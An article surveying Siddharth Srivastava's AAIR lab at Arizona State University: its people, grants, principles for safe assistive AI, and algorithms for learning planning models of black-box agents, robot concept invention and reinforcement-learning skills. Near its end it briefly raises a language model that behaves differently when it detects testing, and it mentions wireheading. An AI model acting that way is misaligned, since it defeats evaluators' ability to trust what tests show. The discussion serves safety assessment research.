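# Siddharth Srivastava's AAIR lab at Arizona State University: students, projects and influence

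## The lab, its members and the principles behind its work

The Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots (AAIR) lab is part of the School of Computing and Augmented Intelligence at Arizona State University (ASU). Siddharth Srivastava, an associate professor of computer science, directs the lab. The group works on automated planning, the branch of AI that chooses sequences of actions to reach a goal, and on learning methods that let robots and digital assistants reuse knowledge across tasks. It also studies how people with no training in AI can find out what such a system can do safely, including when learning or software updates keep changing its abilities.

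### People and robots

Srivastava earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to Coursera's instructor biography, *Siddharth Srivastava, Ph.D*, the dissertation work won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling and an outstanding-dissertation award from the department. Srivastava was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and later a staff scientist at the United Technologies Research Center, also in Berkeley. Some of this earlier work dealt with household robots and "integrated task and motion planning", which means planning the steps of a chore together with the arm and wheel movements each step needs.

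The lab has existed since at least August 2018, when Pulkit Verma started a research post there after three years at the data-storage company NetApp (Verma, 2024, *Curriculum Vitae*). His doctoral thesis concerns ways of assessing an AI system for a particular user from little data, and his expected graduation date was May 2024. Naman Shah works on robots that invent their own symbols and actions from raw sensor data. Rashmeet Kaur Nayyar studies how a learning agent can build up reusable skills over a long series of tasks, and Rushang Karia tests how well large language models reason and translate into formal notation. The projects overlap a good deal, and Verma has written papers with each of the other three.

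Daniel Bramblett, a later member of the lab, studies agents that must act as their users require even though they cannot observe the whole state of the world. Srivastava's Arizona State University page lists a paper by Bramblett on the subject from NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Nhi Tran began a doctorate in the lab in August 2025, after research on AI at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, and lists planning, robotics and human-robot interaction as interests.

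The lab owns three research robots, which its website lists under "People". Alfred is a mobile manipulator (an arm on a moving base), HoShi-R is a Toyota human support robot, and YuMi is a tabletop machine. *Robots at your service* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes Alfred setting a dinner table without a demonstration, using concepts such as "placement" that it had formed itself. Srivastava says the next step is getting the robot to do such jobs reliably every time. The robots also help test theory. Srivastava told The State Press, ASU's student newspaper, that experiments on real robots often expose assumptions hidden in a method, and that many existing methods fail altogether once such an assumption no longer holds (*ASU's AAIR Lab increases autonomous robot reasoning*).

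### Grants

Public money has paid for most of the lab's work, and nearly all of that money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the U.S. Navy's research funder. Most of the dates below come from ASU's project lists and an Arizona Board of Regents grant record, *Adaptive Training and Education for Adaptive AI Systems*.

| Project | Sponsor | Dates |
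|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Contrastive Explanations for Robot-Human Communication (award 1844325) | NSF | September 2018 to August 2021 |
| Human-Aware Planning and Decision Support for Collaborative Complex Decision-Making | ONR | September 2018 to September 2024 |
| AI and the future of work (award OIA 1936997) | NSF, $1 million | Awarded 2019 |
| CAREER award (IIS 1942856) | NSF | Awarded 2020 |
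| Shipboard Assistants for Troubleshooting AI Systems | ONR | May 2021 to April 2024 |
| Risk-aware Communication and Task Planning for Cobots Among Humans | Industry consortium | August 2022 to December 2023 |
| Adaptive Training and Education for Adaptive AI Systems | ONR, $599,997 | May 2023 to April 2026 |

The lab's main question was already present in the 2018 NSF grant. In the project poster *EAGER*, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) divide it into three problems for people who aren't experts in robotics: finding out what a robot can and can't do, understanding what it is doing and why, and reconfiguring it for a new purpose. (Subbarao Kambhampati, an ASU colleague, works on AI systems that model the people they deal with.) The poster emphasizes non-experts because, by its figures, about 2% of the American workforce has a bachelor's degree in computer science or mathematics, and about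 10% has one in any science or engineering field. The project was meant to lay foundations for the remaining 90% to use robots safely.

With the $1 million grant, Srivastava's team applied the same concern to factories. In ASU Now's *What happens when technology advancements threaten to automate people’s jobs?* (2019), he gave the example of a firm that buys an efficient new robot but needs five computer science graduates to run it in place of five current workers. He argued that there are too few such graduates and that sending the workers back to college is not a solution, so the robot itself should teach them. A worker might ask why the robot's arm took a roundabout path, and it would answer that the direct one risked hitting a table, which would teach the worker one of its limits. The ten-member team included specialists in robot control, tutoring systems, law and human systems engineering,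 the study of how people and machines work together. One of them, Katina Michael, doubted that replacing workers saves money, since robots bring their own costs. She also observed that firms tend to cut training as they spend more on equipment, which, if true, strengthens the case for building training into the machine.

A factory robot that learns raises a further difficulty, because a training course taken in January may be out of date by March. *Siddharth Srivastava Awarded NSF Grant on AI and the Future of Work* (2019), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley-based research centre on AI safety, gives the project's central question as how to train people to use systems whose behaviour is expected to change from day to day. The lab calls these adaptive AI systems. The Navy grants extend the question to ships and military training, and Verma co-wrote the proposal for the most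 recent of them while still a student.

The CAREER award supports the lab's planning research. NSF gives these awards to promising younger faculty, and they are usually worth about half a million dollars over five years. Srivastava's award funds work on abstraction, which means describing states or actions in a simplified way that drops whatever is irrelevant to the task. "Bring me a cup of tea" is an abstract instruction because it leaves out where the tea is, how to make it and where to take it. In ASU News' *AI and the science of abstraction*, Srivastava gives the example of a laundry robot that finds a cat asleep in the dirty clothes. No programmer can list every such surprise beforehand, and a robot that calls for help at each one is of little use. The premise of the research is that a robot with the right abstractions can compute a sensible course of action by itself and turn to a human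 only when it has to.

### Two principles and five dimensions

*Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021), a short position paper supported by both NSF awards, sets out the lab's aims most fully. It proposes principles by which anyone could judge a finished AI system, whatever is inside it, and offers no new design for one. It deals with taskable AI systems, such as a household robot that does the laundry or a digital assistant that plans a holiday, which carry out a user's task over many steps.

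Developers usually judge such systems on performance: computing time, the amount of training data, and the quality and risk of the resulting behaviour. Srivastava calls this Level 0. Level I adds principle P1, that the system has to "make it easy for its operators to use it safely". To *use* a system is to instruct it to change its behaviour as desired, whether by code, speech or gesture. Its *operators* are the people who may do so. A self-driving car's operators could be all its passengers or only adults who have passed an exam, depending on whose instructions it takes. *Safety* covers all the system's interactions with its surroundings, physical or online.

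Four dimensions of evaluation come out of P1, and a fifth joins them at the next level:

- **E1:** how inclusive the set of operators is
- **E2:** how easily operators can change the system's behaviour
- **E3:** which tasks the system can be used for
- **E4:** what form of safety guarantee it provides, for instance an upper limit on expected risk under stated conditions
- **E5:** how easy the system is to learn, including the prerequisites and costs of training and whether it can happen on the job

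The first four conflict with one another. A robot vacuum cleaner scores well on E1, since almost anyone can run it, but it does one narrow job, and people accept mishaps such as a cable dragged across the floor because the damage is small. An industrial robot arm can do far more harm, so factories fence people out of its working area while it is active and let only skilled engineers change what it does. Both machines satisfy P1 reasonably well by restricting either the tasks or the people.

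Srivastava finds P1 weak because it assumes the operators are already qualified and ignores how much training that took. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker who gave it an ambiguous order. The manufacturer can reply that a proper operator would have completed a six-week course and phrased the order differently, so the robot was easy for its operators to use safely. Manufacturers can explain away any accident like this by redefining who counts as an operator. P1 also gives them no reason to build a system that people can understand, as long as someone can be trained to handle it.

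P2, the principle of Level II, adds three words to P1: the system must make it easy for its operators to *learn how to* use it safely. Operators are now the people qualified to start learning, and the deployed system must teach them. Needing the six-week course now counts against the system on E5. Srivastava considers P1 enough for the vacuum cleaner, which requires almost no skill from its users, and for a system that never changes and has only a handful of operators. P2 is for adaptive machines that many non-experts will use for many purposes, and he thinks most AI systems in use when the paper appeared would have done poorly on it.

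The change only partly closes the loophole. A maker can still set high entry requirements and then say that the injured worker was not qualified even to begin. But the requirements would at least be on record under E1 and E5, where a buyer or regulator could see them.

The paper's larger claim is that P2 unites research on AI safety with research on the future of work. A system that needs long and costly training fails on E5, which is the labour economist's worry. So does a system that draws the wrong objective from its instructions, or one that "wireheads" (tampers with its own measure of success), because an operator can hardly learn to give such a system instructions precise enough to be safe. The argument about safety is less convincing than the one about training. A system with a hidden fault may be, or seem, very easy to learn. The operator could finish the training quickly, predict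 the machine's behaviour correctly for a month, and then be badly surprised. E5 reveals the fault only if it happens to appear during training. The claim therefore depends mostly on the word "safely", and on whatever independent evidence there is for E4.

Despite its title, the paper contains no numerical metrics. It names the dimensions but gives no scales for them, no rule for trading one against another, and no scores for actual systems. Srivastava leaves all this to future work with specialists in human factors. This is a serious gap because two assessors could rank the vacuum cleaner and the factory arm in opposite orders and both cite the same principles. A usable measure of E5 might be the number of hours a newcomer needs before correctly predicting, nine times in ten, whether the system will complete a given task. Even that would require an agreed set of newcomers and tasks and a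 trustworthy account of what the system actually does.

To make such an account possible, Srivastava proposes in the paper that every AI system should support a minimal interface that lets outside assessors connect it to a simulator, give it high-level instructions and observe what it does. The requirement is modest, because developers already test their systems in simulators and a taskable system must accept instructions anyway. Developers would not have to reveal their internal designs. Srivastava also expects the public to favour products that are easier to assess, but the paper gives no evidence for this prediction.

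Five years later the aim had changed little. Srivastava told The State Press in February 2026 that AI must reach the point where "users can identify what their AI systems can safely do" and then let them do it. This requires assessment methods that stay efficient as the systems change. The emphasis has shifted somewhat from teaching operators to assessing machines, though teaching operators a robot's limits requires knowing those limits first. Bramblett described the lab's current research as measuring which tasks a system can do safely, how often it succeeds, and how confident a user needs to be before assigning it a task. Success rates provide numbers that the 2021 paper lacked, but they relate to E3 and E4 and don't measure the effort of learning to use a system.

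### Planning models

The lab mostly uses planning models to tell users what a machine can do. A planning model lists actions, each with the conditions it needs (its preconditions) and the changes it makes (its effects). Preconditions and effects are both written using predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false in a given state of the world, such as "package p is at location l".

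Take a delivery robot with an action for loading a truck. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for such models, the action looks like this:

```
(:action load-truck
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?t ?l))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for any package, truck and location. The preconditions require the package and the truck to be in the same place. The effects put the package in the truck and remove it from the location. Everything else, such as the truck's position, stays the same.

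This is enough to predict the outcome of a plan. If the package is at the depot but the truck is in the garage, an order to load the package will fail because the second precondition is false. If the plan first drives the truck to the depot, both preconditions hold and the loading succeeds. A mistake in the model leads to specific wrong predictions. If the model omitted the second precondition, the user would expect the robot to load a truck that isn't there. A probabilistic version of PDDL assigns a probability to each outcome, so loading might have a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of leaving the package on the floor.

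A robot built on a classical planner contains a model like this, but many other robots do not. For example, a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands has no readable list of preconditions. Even where a list exists, the manufacturer may keep it secret. In either case the system is a black-box agent, meaning that an assessor can give it tasks and observe it but cannot see its internal workings. A planning model of such an agent describes it from the outside, and is correct to the extent that its predictions match what the agent does.

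The description must also use terms its reader understands. The lab calls the predicates that a particular user knows the "user vocabulary". A warehouse worker can understand "the package is in the truck", but the robot may represent the same fact as several hundred joint angles and pixel values. The worker's vocabulary can be too limited to describe the robot's behavior accurately. If the robot drops heavy packages and the vocabulary has no predicate for weight, no model in that vocabulary can represent the rule, and the failures will look random.

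## Learning what a black-box agent can do by questioning it

The lab builds planning models of black-box agents by experiment. Software gives the agent a short plan to run in a simulator, observes the result and uses it to rule out incorrect models. The approach grew out of Pulkit Verma's doctoral research. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) presented the first version, the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, in *Asking the Right Questions*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. They expect the algorithm to help existing systems meet principle P2, that a system should make it easy for its operators to learn to use it safely.

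### The Agent Interrogation Algorithm

The algorithm needs a user vocabulary, a list of action names and a simulator. Each predicate in the vocabulary comes with a rule that determines from the simulator's state whether the predicate is true. Each action name comes with the objects it applies to; for example, load-truck takes a package, a truck and a location. The agent doesn't need the user's vocabulary or a description of its own actions' preconditions and effects.

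A query is a starting state and a plan. The agent runs the plan in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state in which it stopped.

There are too many possible models to test each one. An action may require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the action sets the fact to the value it already required, which leaves seven. Two actions and five facts give ten action-fact pairs, so there are 7^10 possible models, or about 280 million. For Logistics, a standard test problem about deliveries with six actions and 18 predicates, the number of possible models has 92 digits.

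The algorithm starts with an empty model and fills in one slot at a time. Each slot specifies whether one predicate is positive, negative or absent in the preconditions or effects of one action. These three options give three candidate models that differ only in that slot. The algorithm takes the candidates in pairs and looks for an experiment for which the two predict different results.

An ordinary planner finds that experiment. Planners normally search for actions that reach a goal, such as delivering a parcel. Here the planning problem contains two copies of the world, one for each candidate, and the goal is to reach a state where the copies differ or a step that only one candidate allows. The resulting plan is the query. Verma and colleagues prove that this planning problem has a solution exactly when some query of this kind can separate the two candidates.

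Suppose the algorithm has determined that loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same place, and that it puts the package in the truck. It still has to determine whether the package stops being at the depot, so it compares two candidate models, "stays" and "leaves". From a state with the truck and the package both at the depot, the planner finds a one-step plan to load the package. Under "stays", the package ends up both in the truck and at the depot. Under "leaves", it is only in the truck. The agent runs the plan, the package is no longer at the depot, and the algorithm discards "stays".

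One answer like this eliminates many models, because the discarded candidate still had empty slots and every complete model made by filling them would contain the same mistake. Each slot can be filled in three ways, so a candidate with ten empty slots stands for 59,049 models.

Sometimes the agent cannot finish the plan. Early on, the algorithm may not have accounted for the package's location, and may test the effects of loading from a state where the truck is at the depot and the package isn't. The agent fails at the first step, which gives no information about the effects of loading, so the algorithm keeps both candidates. It then searches states collected earlier by random walks in the simulator for one that includes the facts of the failed state and in which loading works. It varies the additional facts one at a time to determine which of them the action depends on, and fills in those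 slots before going on.

The main theorem is that the algorithm always terminates and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own. The theorem assumes a correct simulator and a deterministic agent whose behavior fits a model with simple preconditions (a list of facts joined by "and") and fixed effects, all written in the user's predicates. In practice, the recovery step also requires the stock to contain a state in which the failed action works. The experiments used at most 60 such states per problem.

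Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten agents without showing it the agents' models, which came from international planning competitions. It needed 17 queries for Gripper, 68 for Logistics and 535 for Freecell, a card game with 100 predicates and ten actions, or roughly one query for every two to four slots. A Logistics query took about 24 milliseconds and a Freecell query more than two seconds. Because these agents were built from planning models, the theorem's main assumption was guaranteed to hold. In a somewhat harder test, two simulated games returned pictures instead of lists of facts, and the researchers wrote image classifiers to recognize each predicate. The algorithm recovered the correct models after an average of 201 queries for one game and 252 for the other.

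They also compared it with FAMA, an earlier program that learns from recordings of an agent's behavior. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as more recordings arrived, so a user could not tell when to stop. The recordings were random three-step sequences, though, and better ones might have helped FAMA.

### Discovering capabilities

A user may learn very little from a list of an agent's actions. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, Link must defeat the monster Ganon, take a key and escape through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes, but whether it can defeat Ganon depends on how well it plans, which a description of the keystrokes cannot show. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) therefore drops the requirement that someone supply a list of what to describe.

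Their algorithm gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through. It translates these into the user's vocabulary and deletes consecutive repeats, since many pixel-level states look the same to the user. Each change that remains, such as Ganon going from alive to not alive, is a candidate capability. The algorithm then replaces particular objects with placeholders and merges the candidates that match.

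A few recordings cannot reveal every condition, so the algorithm completes the descriptions with queries built as before. It gives the agent two states and checks whether the agent can get from the first to the second, because the agent has no "defeat Ganon" command that the algorithm could use. If the agent can go from a state with a living Ganon next to Link to the same state without Ganon, the algorithm rejects the candidate that requires Ganon to be dead already.

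The guarantees now also require local connectivity, meaning that the agent can move between any two detailed states that look identical in the user vocabulary. For example, the Zelda vocabulary has no predicate for the direction Link is facing, although Link must face Ganon to strike. The description is still correct because Link can turn on the spot, but it would sometimes be wrong if he couldn't.

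To test whether the descriptions help people, the researchers recruited 108 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half read descriptions of the keystrokes and half read descriptions of six discovered capabilities. Each participant then saw five pairs of game screens and chose a sequence that would lead from one screen to the other. After screening, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group, although the paper reports discarding 23 responses, which should leave 85 people, not 84. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions and more accurate. Some of this advantage is probably due to the length of the keystroke answers, which ran to ten or more key presses. The questions were mainly about how to reach a state, so the study is weaker evidence that people can recognize what an agent can't do.

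### Agents that change

After a software update, the original algorithm can start again from scratch, but it then repeats every query. DAAISy, the system Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava present in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (2022), instead uses the old model and a small set of observations of the changed agent to choose its queries and revise the model. If an update lets the delivery robot load packages from the neighbouring bay, one recording of this contradicts the old precondition, and the system can examine loading without relearning how the robot drives. A change that doesn't appear in the recordings is presumably much harder to detect.

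### Chance outcomes

In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) remove the assumption that an action always has the same result. In their example, a café robot trying to pick up an item succeeds with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and does nothing with probability 0.1.

Their algorithm, QACE, first learns the preconditions and the set of possible outcomes, without the probabilities. Its queries use policies instead of fixed plans because the robot may end up somewhere unexpected. A policy assigns a capability to each state the robot might reach. The agent runs the policy several times (five in the experiments). In the second phase, QACE estimates each probability by counting. If the robot picked up the item in 35 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.7.

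If the vocabulary can express the agent's true model, the first phase finds exactly the outcomes that are possible. The estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of runs grows, provided that each capability has a state in which an observer can tell all its outcomes apart. A finite number of runs can miss rare outcomes, which may be the ones that matter for safety. For example, an outcome with a 1% chance will fail to appear in 50 runs about 60% of the time.

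The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a driving agent and an elevator controller. QACE learned from one small problem with at most seven objects, and they then checked the model on larger ones. On the four agents that allowed a comparison, it needed at most 4% of the samples that GLIB-G, a version of the best earlier method, used to reach its final accuracy. It was also faster on three of the four, while GLIB was slightly faster on a warehouse robot with only two capabilities. QACE needs the names of the capabilities in advance, a requirement that earlier work had removed.

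### Foundation models that plan

In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) both discover an agent's capabilities and model their chance outcomes, and they apply the method to agents that run on language models. They define a capability by an intent, such as "the kitchen is clean", and record what happens when the agent pursues it. The conditions for an outcome may contain "or" as well as "and". In their example, a robot that has the vacuum and is either charged or at the charger will clean the room 75% of the time, often running down its battery.

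The algorithm, PCML, finds its first intents from changes seen during a random walk in the simulator. It then keeps two models of each capability that both fit all the data so far. The pessimistic model applies a rule only in states where the agent has shown that behavior. The optimistic model applies the rule in every state except those where the agent has behaved differently. If the robot has cleaned the kitchen once, with a full battery and the door open, the pessimistic model predicts success only in that situation, while the optimistic model also predicts it with the door closed. The algorithm lacks evidence wherever the two models differ.

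To find such places, PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible sequences of capabilities and scores each capability *c* in a state *s* as

Q(s,c) + κ√(ln N(s) / N(s,c))

Q is the estimated value of the choice, and it is high when the choice leads to states where the two models' predictions differ widely. N(s) counts visits to the state and N(s,c) counts how often the search has tried that capability there, so the second term favors capabilities tried less often, with the constant κ setting how strongly. The agent runs the resulting policy several times. PCML then adds the results to its data, rebuilds both models and starts the search again. When time runs out or new queries stop adding information, PCML returns the pessimistic model because it is the safer of the two.

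Bramblett and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary can express the true model and the agent has shown every possible effect in every state, then the two models match the true model whenever they match each other. A complete match is hard to reach because the pessimistic model covers only states already observed. By the paper's definitions, it requires trying the capability in practically every state the vocabulary can describe, which is about a million states for twenty true-or-false facts.

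The agents tested included one running on GPT-4.1-mini in a small grid world with locked doors and lava, and a simulated robot arm with Llama-3.1-8B selecting its skills. Variational distance measured the average gap between the probabilities in the learned model and the frequencies in fresh runs of the agent. Compared with random exploration, the better version of PCML reduced this gap by about 60% in the grid world and about 20% for the robot arm, whose behavior was very erratic. Random exploration is a weak baseline, and some runs had time limits of up to two days.

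The models it learned are more interesting than the averages. The grid-world agent could fetch the blue key from the southwest quarter of the grid 80% of the time when it started in the northwest quarter, but failed when it started near the key. When asked to go to the northwest, it succeeded 10% of the time, and along the way it would pick up a key and open a door it didn't need. The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40%. Few users would guess these limits from the command names. Both language models are small and now well behind the best, so the failure rates apply only to these agents, but the method for finding them should work on stronger ones, at least in worlds this small.

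### What black-box tests can certify

All these methods draw conclusions about situations in which nobody tested the agent. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that testing only some cases can't, in general, establish that a system is right in every case. It compares a perfect system with one that fails only on a single block of inputs at a random location. A tester who never tries an input from the block sees identical behavior from both. With 40-bit inputs there are about 1.1 trillion cases, and a tester who runs 137 million of them will miss a block of 2,001 failures at least three times out of four. Inspecting the program might expose the block, but a black-box tester can't inspect it. The faulty program can be simple, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

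The lab's theorems are consistent with this result because they cover only agents that fit an assumed form. Wu and colleagues note that some families of systems are easy to certify, such as the parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any wrong parity function errs on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm relies on similar structure. If loading depends only on whether the truck and the package are in the same place, the result of a test at one depot holds for every depot. But if the robot also fails to load one particular package at one particular depot, no model of the assumed form describes it, and the theorem no longer applies.

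PCML relaxes that assumption by allowing any logical condition over the vocabulary, so it can describe much more unusual agents than the 2019 algorithm can. But this also means that success in one state doesn't guarantee success in another, which is why its theorem needs such wide coverage. Average success rates are easier to establish. Wu and colleagues point out that random samples from a fixed set of conditions give a reliable average regardless of how the system works inside. Estimating that a robot loads packages correctly 90% of the time in an ordinary week therefore requires far weaker assumptions than claiming that it will never drop one.

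Modeling even a well-behaved agent requires a suitable vocabulary, and none of the algorithms can invent a missing predicate. Without a predicate for weight, a long run of tests with light packages would produce, with high confidence, a misleading model of a robot that drops heavy ones.

The simulator matters as much. Verma and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that the learned model is correct only "as per the simulations", and they leave checking the simulator to other research. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, every query may return the same wrong answer, and more queries will not help. The QACE paper adds that users may have no simulator, and leaves open when it is safe to query a real machine.

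The guarantees also assume that the agent behaves in use as it did under test. This is reasonable for a planner with fixed code, but much less safe for a system that keeps learning or a language model that can pick up on signs that it is being tested. DAAISy can update a model after someone has observed a change, but if an agent behaves differently only outside the simulator, DAAISy has no observed change to work from. The blog *אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם* describes a 2026 paper by Vishal Srivastava (not the lab's director), *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, as a mathematical case that black-box testing is insufficient. For this assumption, the problem is clear without a theorem, because if two agents behave identically in the simulator, every query returns the same answer for both, however differently they act in the warehouse.

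## Robot concepts, reusable skills and tests for language models

The questioning methods need a person to supply the vocabulary, whereas Shah's robots and Nayyar's learning agents form their own concepts from experience. Karia's main project tests whether a language model can put formal notation into English without changing the meaning, which it would need to do to explain such concepts.

### Concepts from demonstrations

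Before a robot can plan how to stack planks, an engineer normally has to define relations such as "on" and "holding", and actions such as "pick up", with each action's preconditions and effects. This takes expert time, and some tasks have no obvious vocabulary. Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *From Reals to Logic and Back*, give the example of parking a truck with its trailer, for which planning researchers have no useful set of high-level actions. Earlier programs could invent either the relations or the actions if an engineer supplied the other. Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava (2025), in *From Real World to Logic and Back*, describe their method as the first known to invent relational concepts directly from raw recordings without being given any actions.

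Each recording gives the robot's joint angles and the position and orientation of every object from moment to moment. Nobody marks where one step ends and the next begins. The method, LAMP, then proceeds in five steps:

1. It converts positions into relative ones, such as the gripper's position measured from the can. The can may stand anywhere, but a gripper holding it is always in roughly the same place relative to it.
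2. It searches for small regions of this relative space that successful runs tend to enter. A region's score is the fraction of successful runs that enter it, divided by its share of the whole space. If 90% of runs enter a region that takes up 1% of the space, the region scores 90. The whole space scores 1.
3. It turns each high-scoring region into a relation, which is true when the two objects are positioned inside the region. The region around the can becomes a relation that people would call "holding". Other relations record whether a region has room left, since a gripper holds one can and a table holds many.
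4. It rewrites each recording as a series of lists of true relations and replaces particular objects with placeholders. It then groups together all changes that add and remove the same relations, and each group becomes an action.
5. It takes the changed relations as the action's effects. The preconditions are the relations that held every time the change occurred, minus those that never change and involve none of the affected objects.

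The result is a planning model like the one in the load-truck example. For a new task, an ordinary planner finds a sequence of actions, the learned regions supply suitable positions, and a motion planner computes the arm movements.

The preconditions tend to be stricter than necessary. If the robot in the recordings always picked planks up from a table, the model will require the plank to be on a table, even if the arm could also pick it up from a shelf.

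Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava's *From Reals to Logic and Back*, an earlier draft of the 2025 paper, describes tests in five settings: two kinds of plank construction, café deliveries, laying a dinner table and packing a box. Training tasks had one to three objects, and each setting had 12 test tasks. The robot learned from at most 200 demonstrations, half of them failed attempts, and 40 successful ones were enough for a useful model. After training with three planks, a simulated YuMi robot built structures with 30 and a real Fetch robot built structures with 18. In the published paper, the largest increase in the number of objects is 18-fold, and the learned models perform about as well as models written by hand.

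The draft compares its method with a planner that uses an expert's model and with Code as Policies, a 2023 method in which a language model writes the robot's program. The planner solved every test task. Code as Policies solved only very simple ones, even though the researchers gave it hand-written actions and let it retry after failures. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

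The robot handles larger problems by using the same few relations many more times. A tower of 30 planks needs a much longer plan than one of three, but its planks are still parallel to each other or on top of each other. Shah and colleagues' 2024 version could also add new relations while working on new problems. Neither result shows that a robot trained on planks could handle rope.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes the robot knows the type and exact position of every object and that each action always has the same result. These assumptions often fail in a real kitchen, where a mug may be hidden behind the kettle or slip from the gripper. The researchers list handling chance outcomes as future work. In the 2024 version, the learned model also transfers only between robots with similarly shaped grippers.

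### Skills for a stream of tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. This can be very slow when the reward comes only at the end. A simulated taxi rewarded only for delivering its passenger may drive around for thousands of steps before it happens to do everything in the right order. If the next passenger waits somewhere else, a basic learner has to start over.

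*Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, AAAI 2025) addresses this with a system called CHiRP. It learns options, which are reusable multi-step skills, each with a starting condition, a way of acting and a stopping condition. "Drive to the passenger" could be one. The agent faces a series of related tasks in which the start, goal, rewards and effects of actions can all change.

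CHiRP first has to work out which differences between states matter. It begins by treating all states as one, and it keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it computes the error in that estimate:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The agent loses little by treating a group of states alike if their errors are similar, but a group whose errors vary widely probably mixes states that require different behavior, so CHiRP splits it. The splits form a tree, with the single group at the top and the finest distinctions at the bottom.

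In the taxi world, the taxi's exact position matters most near the passenger before pickup and near the destination afterward, so the tree becomes more detailed in those places. Elsewhere, a whole quarter of the map can remain one state.

CHiRP uses this difference to set where one skill ends and another begins. It looks for variables that rarely change but whose values the tree divides finely, such as whether the passenger is aboard. It then checks which branches of the tree apply at each step of a successful run. Picking up the passenger switches the relevant branches, so CHiRP puts a boundary there. A second measure, based on how far apart two states are in the tree, can divide a long drive into reaching the right quarter of the map and then finding the exact spot. Each stretch between boundaries becomes an option. In large taxi problems, CHiRP found four options: drive to the passenger,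 pick up, drive to the destination and drop off.

Given a new task, CHiRP searches for a chain of options in which each one ends where the next can start. If there is a gap, it creates a new option with only a start and an end, and learns by trial and error how to get from one to the other. If an option fails, the agent makes a new plan from wherever it is. An agent driving a taxi to a new destination can therefore reuse its skill for picking up passengers and practice the unfamiliar part of the route.

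The researchers tested CHiRP in five simulated worlds: a maze, a set of four rooms, an office with coffee and mail to deliver, the taxi world and a Minecraft-style crafting game. In each, the agent received 20 random tasks in a row, with a fixed number of steps for each task. The step count included all the practice used to build the tree and the options. A task counted as solved if the learned behavior reached the goal in at least 90 of 100 trial runs. The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times.

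In every world, CHiRP solved more tasks than all three baselines in the same number of steps. CAT+RL, an earlier method from the lab that builds the same kind of tree but no options, came second. PPO (a widely used general-purpose algorithm) and Option-Critic (which also learns options) failed to solve tasks within the step limit. Nayyar and Srivastava report that CHiRP needs orders of magnitude less data, but for methods that ran out of steps, the experiment shows only that they need more steps than the limit allowed.

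The comparison with CAT+RL is more useful than the one with PPO. CHiRP and CAT+RL split states in the same way, so most of CHiRP's lead should come from reusing and planning with options. The comparison with PPO partly reflects the choice of problems, because the researchers picked worlds that divide naturally into subtasks and give sparse rewards, and PPO is known to struggle under those conditions.

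CHiRP's main limitation is that it needs a list of meaningful variables. In the taxi example, an engineer has already defined "passenger aboard" as a separate variable. If CHiRP had only camera images, it would have no such variable to build its boundaries on. It also needs a simulator to practice in, and it aims to reach the goal but doesn't guarantee the best route.

A later system, PEARL, extends the splitting to actions. In *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava (2026) consider agents that must choose both an action and an amount, such as how far to move left. In an open room, a rough choice between 0.25 and 0.5 units may be enough, while in a narrow passage the agent may need to stay below 0.1. PEARL begins with one range for each action and divides it only where more precision seems to help. Early in training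 it relies on the spread of the errors δ, as CHiRP does, then gradually gives more weight to the spread of the estimated values, which are unreliable at first. Nayyar and colleagues report that PEARL learns from markedly fewer samples than the best existing methods for such problems.

### From logic to English and back

Karia, a co-author of QACE and PCML, first worked on generalized planning, the search for solutions that work for a family of problems, such as deliveries with any number of packages. Karia's 2022 paper with Nayyar and Srivastava dealt with problems that involve chance, and a 2024 paper with Verma and others covered environments that change over time.

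People increasingly use language models to turn English requirements into formal specifications or code, and to explain formal text in English. Srivastava's language-model project addresses the difficulty of testing these translations. Testing normally takes human experts, and a fixed set of test questions may end up in a later model's training data. Automatic scores based on similar wording can also mislead. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) compares "the weather status was sunny yesterday and is raining today" with the same sentence ending in "is not raining today". The sentences contradict each other, but they score 0.74 on BLEU, a standard similarity measure on which identical sentences score 1.

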